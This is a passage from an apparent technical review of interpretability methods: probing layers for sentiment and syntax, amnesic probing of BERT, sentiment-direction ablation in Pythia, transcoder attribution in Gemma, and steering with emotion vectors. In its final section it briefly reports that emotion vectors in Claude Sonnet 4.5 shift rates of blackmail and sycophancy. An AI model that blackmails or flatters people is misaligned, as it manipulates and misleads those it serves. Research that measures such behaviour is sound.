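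For example, "The film was not bad." and "The film was not good." could both continue with "It" or "I", so the final vectors after the full stop can be very similar even though the opinions are opposite.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested the same layers on the same school science questions in two ways. A linear probe was most accurate between 25% and 75% of the model's depth, then declined. When they applied the model's own output matrix to each layer's vector, accuracy stayed flat until about halfway and then rose towards the end. Prediction of ordinary text also improved until the last layer.

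If the next token has to express the meaning, the best layer for decoding it comes later. *ReverseEOL* (2026) tested prompts such as PromptEOL, which asks a model to sum up a sentence in one word, on LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B. The last layer still worked less well than earlier ones for measuring sentence similarity, but the second-to-last layer was the best or close to it. This resembles the result for emotions in tweets, which could be decoded from much later layers when the prompt asked for the emotion.

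The training objective matters as well. Skean and colleagues found that an image model trained to predict the next patch of a picture did best in its intermediate layers, while four image models trained in other ways improved up to the last layer. Among models trained to produce embeddings, *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) reports that jina-embeddings-v4 searched visual documents best with token vectors from its final layer, which beat every intermediate layer by more than 2.5 points. In Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B, the final layer scored 80.10, almost the same as the best layer's 80.16.

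The final layer may still hold the information even though the score is lower there. The uniqueness proof by Nikolaou and colleagues covers a decoder's final layer too. A linear probe may do worse because the information is now in a non-linear form, or because the information accounts for so little of the variation between vectors that the probe needs more examples to find it.

In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) followed the word "ashamed" through a 12-block BERT trained to classify film reviews. At each layer, they listed the rows of the embedding table closest to the word's vector. Up to layer 9, the closest row was the one for "ashamed" itself, with words such as "embarrassed" and "shame" nearby. By layer 11, "ashamed" had dropped out of the top five. At layer 12 the list included "2005", "courses" and "productive",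 even though the model uses that layer to decide whether a review is favourable.

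## Whether the model uses what a probe can read

Researchers add a probe from outside, and the model never receives its answer. If a probe can read sentiment at layer 12, the later blocks may use that information, use another copy of it, or ignore it. Going from the probe's success to the model's behaviour takes three claims, and each needs more evidence than the one before:

| Claim | Evidence |
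|---|---|
| A probe can read the property at layer $N$ | The probe beats a stated baseline on held-out examples |
| The model represents the property at layer $N$ | The score also follows the property when wording, topic and dataset change, and correlated cues can't explain it |
| The model uses the property at layer $N$ | Changing that information at layer $N$, and little else, also changes the output in the way the property predicts |

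Static word vectors are enough to identify emotions in stories that don't name them, so a good score on such stories doesn't establish that a model represents the emotion itself. A model can also represent a property without using it. Ravichander and others found that models encode linguistic properties even when their task doesn't require those properties.

### Removing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed a property from BERT-base's vectors and checked whether the model became worse at predicting words. They trained a linear classifier with weights $W$, then projected every vector onto the space that this classifier can't read:

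$$x \leftarrow P x, \qquad \text{where } WP = 0.$$

A new classifier may still predict the property from other directions, so they repeated the procedure until a classifier did at most about a point better than always choosing the most common label.

Removing directions can damage a vector whatever information they hold, so a second version removed the same number of random directions. These are the results at the final layer, in per cent:

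| Property | Directions removed, of 768 | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy, intact | Random directions removed | Property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 94.1 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
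| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Probes identified phrase boundaries well above the roughly 59% accuracy of always choosing the most common label, but removing this information didn't hurt word prediction. Earlier blocks may still have used it. Part-of-speech information clearly mattered to the output. The result for grammatical relations is much less informative, because removing 738 random directions did nearly as much damage as removing the information about those relations.

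The input in this test included the word BERT had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid that word, removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered BERT's accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 54.6%. The effect was largest on function words. Accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%.

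They also removed the tags from one layer at a time and let the remaining blocks run. With hidden words, removal hurt performance most around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read the tags accurately only towards the end of the network. With visible words, probes could read the tags at every layer, but removal hurt most at layer 11, where it lowered the score by 41 points. Tenney and colleagues had placed parts of speech early in BERT's pipeline because their probes could resolve them there. The layer where a property is easiest to read can therefore be far from the layer where removing it matters most.

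Removing a property at one layer can have little effect even if the model uses the property there, because later blocks can restore it. When the property was removed from any of the first seven layers and the words were visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. The method removes only what a linear classifier can detect, and later blocks can rebuild the property from what remains.

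### Removing the sentiment direction

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, tested a single direction. They derived it from short template reviews, such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it", and their negative counterparts. One of their methods, distributed alignment search, looks for the direction whose value has the greatest influence on the model's output. For a direction $w$ of length one, removing it means

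$$x \leftarrow x - (w\cdot x)\,w.$$

One test used real film reviews that Pythia-2.8B had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the sentiment direction from every token at every layer reduced accuracy to 62%, while removing random directions changed it by less than 1%. Since guessing would give 50%, the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance, or 76%. This is strong evidence that the model uses the direction, but it doesn't show which layers matter, because the intervention covered all of them.

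Removing the direction only at commas caused an 18-point drop. A comma has the same embedding in a favourable review as in an unfavourable one, so attention must have brought the sentiment there from other words. In short stories about people who love or hate parties, the model relied more on punctuation when the relevant sentence was further back. With 22 irrelevant tokens in between, changing the vectors at the full stop had slightly more effect than changing those of the sentence before it.

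Tigges and colleagues also followed 27 negated words, such as "fail" in "You never fail", through GPT-2 small. Between the first and tenth layers, the word's score along one version of the sentiment direction changed sign in 96% of cases. The score first reflected the sentiment of the word itself and later the meaning of the phrase.

The direction that reads sentiment best may not be the one that changes the output most. In Pythia-1.4B, swapping values between the vectors of positive and negative reviews, along a direction found by distributed alignment search, reversed the model's answer in 53.5% of cases at the best layer. The same swap along a direction found by logistic regression, an ordinary linear probe, reversed it in 16.8% at that direction's best layer. But in GPT-2 small, the logistic regression direction was slightly better at telling positive tokens from negative ones, with 89%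 accuracy against 86%. The comparison is loose because these results come from different models.

On real reviews, these exchanges generally worked best near the middle of the network. Tigges and colleagues say that a direction reflecting only the word embeddings should have worked best in the first or last layer. They explain the result in terms of abstract concepts, but call this explanation speculative.

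### What produces a probe's score

Other experiments trace a probe's score back to the computations that produced it. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit and colleagues replaced each MLP with a transcoder, which works like a sparse autoencoder but approximates the MLP's output. They could then estimate how much each feature contributed to a chosen number, such as the probe's score.

In most work of this kind, that number is the model's score for its next token. Palit and colleagues also used the probe's score,

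$$S = w\cdot x^l,$$

where $w$ is the difference between the average last-token vectors of the positive and negative examples, scaled to length one. The two targets can involve different features. If a harassment report quotes an insult and the next word is "removed", tracing that word explains the continuation but may miss how the model recognised the insult.

For each prompt, they sorted the features into those that contributed only to the probe's score, only to the next token, or to both. They then switched off each group. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 blocks:

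| Concept and layer | Score, intact | Probe-only features off | Output-only features off | Shared features off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, 22 | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Sentiment, 21 | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Reasoning, 15 | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness, 14 | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

The percentages show how often the most likely next token changed. For toxicity, removing the probe-only features cut the score by 60% but never changed the next token. Removing the output-only features changed the token every time but barely changed the score. So what a probe reads can change a lot without affecting the model's immediate output.

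Palit and colleagues conclude that separate mechanisms represent a concept and generate the output, but their experiment supports a narrower conclusion. They chose the probe-only features because they contributed little to the next token, so it isn't surprising that removing them left the token unchanged. Those features might still alter the token's probability or affect later words. Removing the shared features lowered the toxicity score even more and changed the token in 38% of prompts, so the two mechanisms overlap. The published comparisons also don't test removing an equal number of random features.

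The separation is weaker for truthfulness. Removing the probe-only features lowered the score by 29% and changed the next token in a quarter of prompts, while removing the shared features lowered the score by 93%.

In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, removing the probe-only features for truthfulness had no measurable effect on the score. The probe was only 55.2% accurate at the chosen layer, and there were about 11 probe-only features, so there was little to remove. For the other three concepts, removing the probe-only features changed the score but never the next token.

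The sentiment result in the Llama model is hard to interpret, however. The probe was only 63.0% accurate, and switching off its features moved the score from −0.47 to 2.40. Palit and colleagues call this a reduction in magnitude, although 2.40 is further from zero. They suggest that a model of this size encodes sentiment weakly, but a poor choice of direction is a more likely reason, because Di Palma and colleagues reached 93.5% on the same collection of reviews with the last token of a Llama model of the same size.

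Palit and colleagues also found that the structure of these feature networks, such as how concentrated their influence is, predicted a probe's accuracy at layers left out of the analysis. In Gemma, the predicted and actual accuracies had a rank correlation of 0.91. In Llama, the correlation fell to 0.34 after they removed the average differences between concepts, and its confidence interval included zero. Even a good prediction would explain why a probe works at a layer but would not show that the model depends on what the probe reads.

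### Why sentiment can consolidate late

The layers in the table are what Palit and colleagues call belief points. Like Kunz and Kuhlmann, they wanted the layer that adds the information, not one that only carries it forward. The belief point is the layer where the average probe score of the positive examples, rather than accuracy, rises most from the previous layer. Accuracy at that layer must also be within a few per cent of its peak. By this measure, sentiment consolidates at layer 21 of 26, though many other studies have decoded it much earlier.

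The score can rise without the probe becoming more accurate. If every vector doubles in length from one layer to the next but keeps its direction, all the scores double, yet a probe still separates the same examples. Vectors in the residual stream often grow with depth, which favours late belief points. Requiring near-peak accuracy also excludes an early layer where the probe works well but slightly less well than in later layers.

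Probes could read toxicity from Gemma's early layers, even though the belief point for toxicity was layer 22. Two features in the first block, which respond to insults and expletives, accounted for much of the differences in probe score between prompts.

The features most closely related to the sentiment score were also mainly in the first 11 blocks. But the most informative feature responded almost equally to favourable and unfavourable reviews, so it probably detected the language of film reviews. The presence of individual features explained only 8% of the variation in sentiment scores at layer 21. Palit and colleagues suggest that the rest depends on combining words across the sentence, as negation and metaphor require. Early words can be enough to classify many reviews, while later blocks refine or strengthen the result.

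### One direction among many

Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* that a probe may depend very little on any one direction. They wrote nine short stories for eight emotions and a neutral state, had a language model paraphrase each one 50 times, and averaged Qwen3-4B's last-token vectors for each story at layer 35 of 36. They used the direction along which the nine averages varied most as their valence direction. Without sentiment labels, it ranked favourable film reviews above unfavourable ones with an AUC of 0.832.

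An ordinary sentiment probe on the full vectors had an AUC of 0.909. When Radwan and colleagues removed the valence direction and retrained the probe, the AUC fell only to 0.907. Removing random directions had an even smaller effect, so the valence direction carries some sentiment information, but nearly all the information useful to the probe was also available in the rest of the vector.

A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a vector contains ten numbers, each equal to $+1$ for a favourable review or $-1$ for an unfavourable one, plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. A probe that averages $k$ of these numbers has an accuracy of

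$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{k}}{2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. One number gives 69%, all ten give 94%, and any nine give 93%. Each number is informative, but a retrained probe hardly misses it.

The retrained probe's accuracy doesn't show which numbers the model uses. If the next block reads only the first number, the model loses access to sentiment when that number is removed, even though a new probe can still reach 93%. If the next block reads only the other nine, removing the first doesn't change the output. A new probe can learn to use a different copy, but the blocks can't because their weights are fixed. Pythia could therefore lose most of its sentiment accuracy when Tigges and colleagues removed one direction, while Radwan and colleagues' retrained probe lost almost nothing.

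BERT's vectors also contained many directions that a probe could use. Elazar and colleagues had to remove 22 directions before probes failed to tell whether a phrase ended at a word, even though that question has only two answers. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise questions whether one direction can fully capture sentiment, because the direction found can vary with the data and the probe's training.

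Redundancy also complicates claims about layers, because information usually stays in the residual stream, though its direction may change. Radwan and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only 0.291 between the valence directions at the input and final layers. Removing a direction at one layer may miss copies at other tokens or in other directions, while removing it from every layer can't show where the model uses it. Patching individual components can narrow this down, as it did for split words and for emotion at the last token, but each result applies to a particular position and task.

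### Steering with emotion vectors

Steering is another way to test whether a direction matters to a model's behaviour, and the emotion vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are a prominent example. Barenholtz describes how they built them. Claude wrote 12 stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, and the researchers averaged its internal vectors from the 50th token onward. With $\mu_e$ for the average over one emotion's stories and $\mu_{-e}$ for the average over the others, the emotion vector is

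$$v_e = (I-P)(\mu_e-\mu_{-e}).$$

$P$ projects onto the directions that account for half the variation in a set of neutral dialogues. Removing these directions reduces the influence of differences unrelated to emotion.

Sofroniew and colleagues report that these representations affect Claude's behaviour, including its rates of blackmail and sycophancy. Static word vectors can't explain these effects, because they aren't part of Claude's computation.

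Steering has also worked in smaller models. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) reports steering Gemma-2-9B at layer 9 and Llama-3-8B at layer 7 with features from sparse autoencoders. Stronger steering generally made the generated sentences score higher for the intended emotion.

A steering vector might produce this result only by making emotional words more likely. Changes in blackmail are harder to explain through vocabulary alone, because they involve what the model does. As with the appraisal directions of Tak and colleagues, though, steering shows that the later blocks respond to the added vector but doesn't show how much they depend on that direction in ordinary use.
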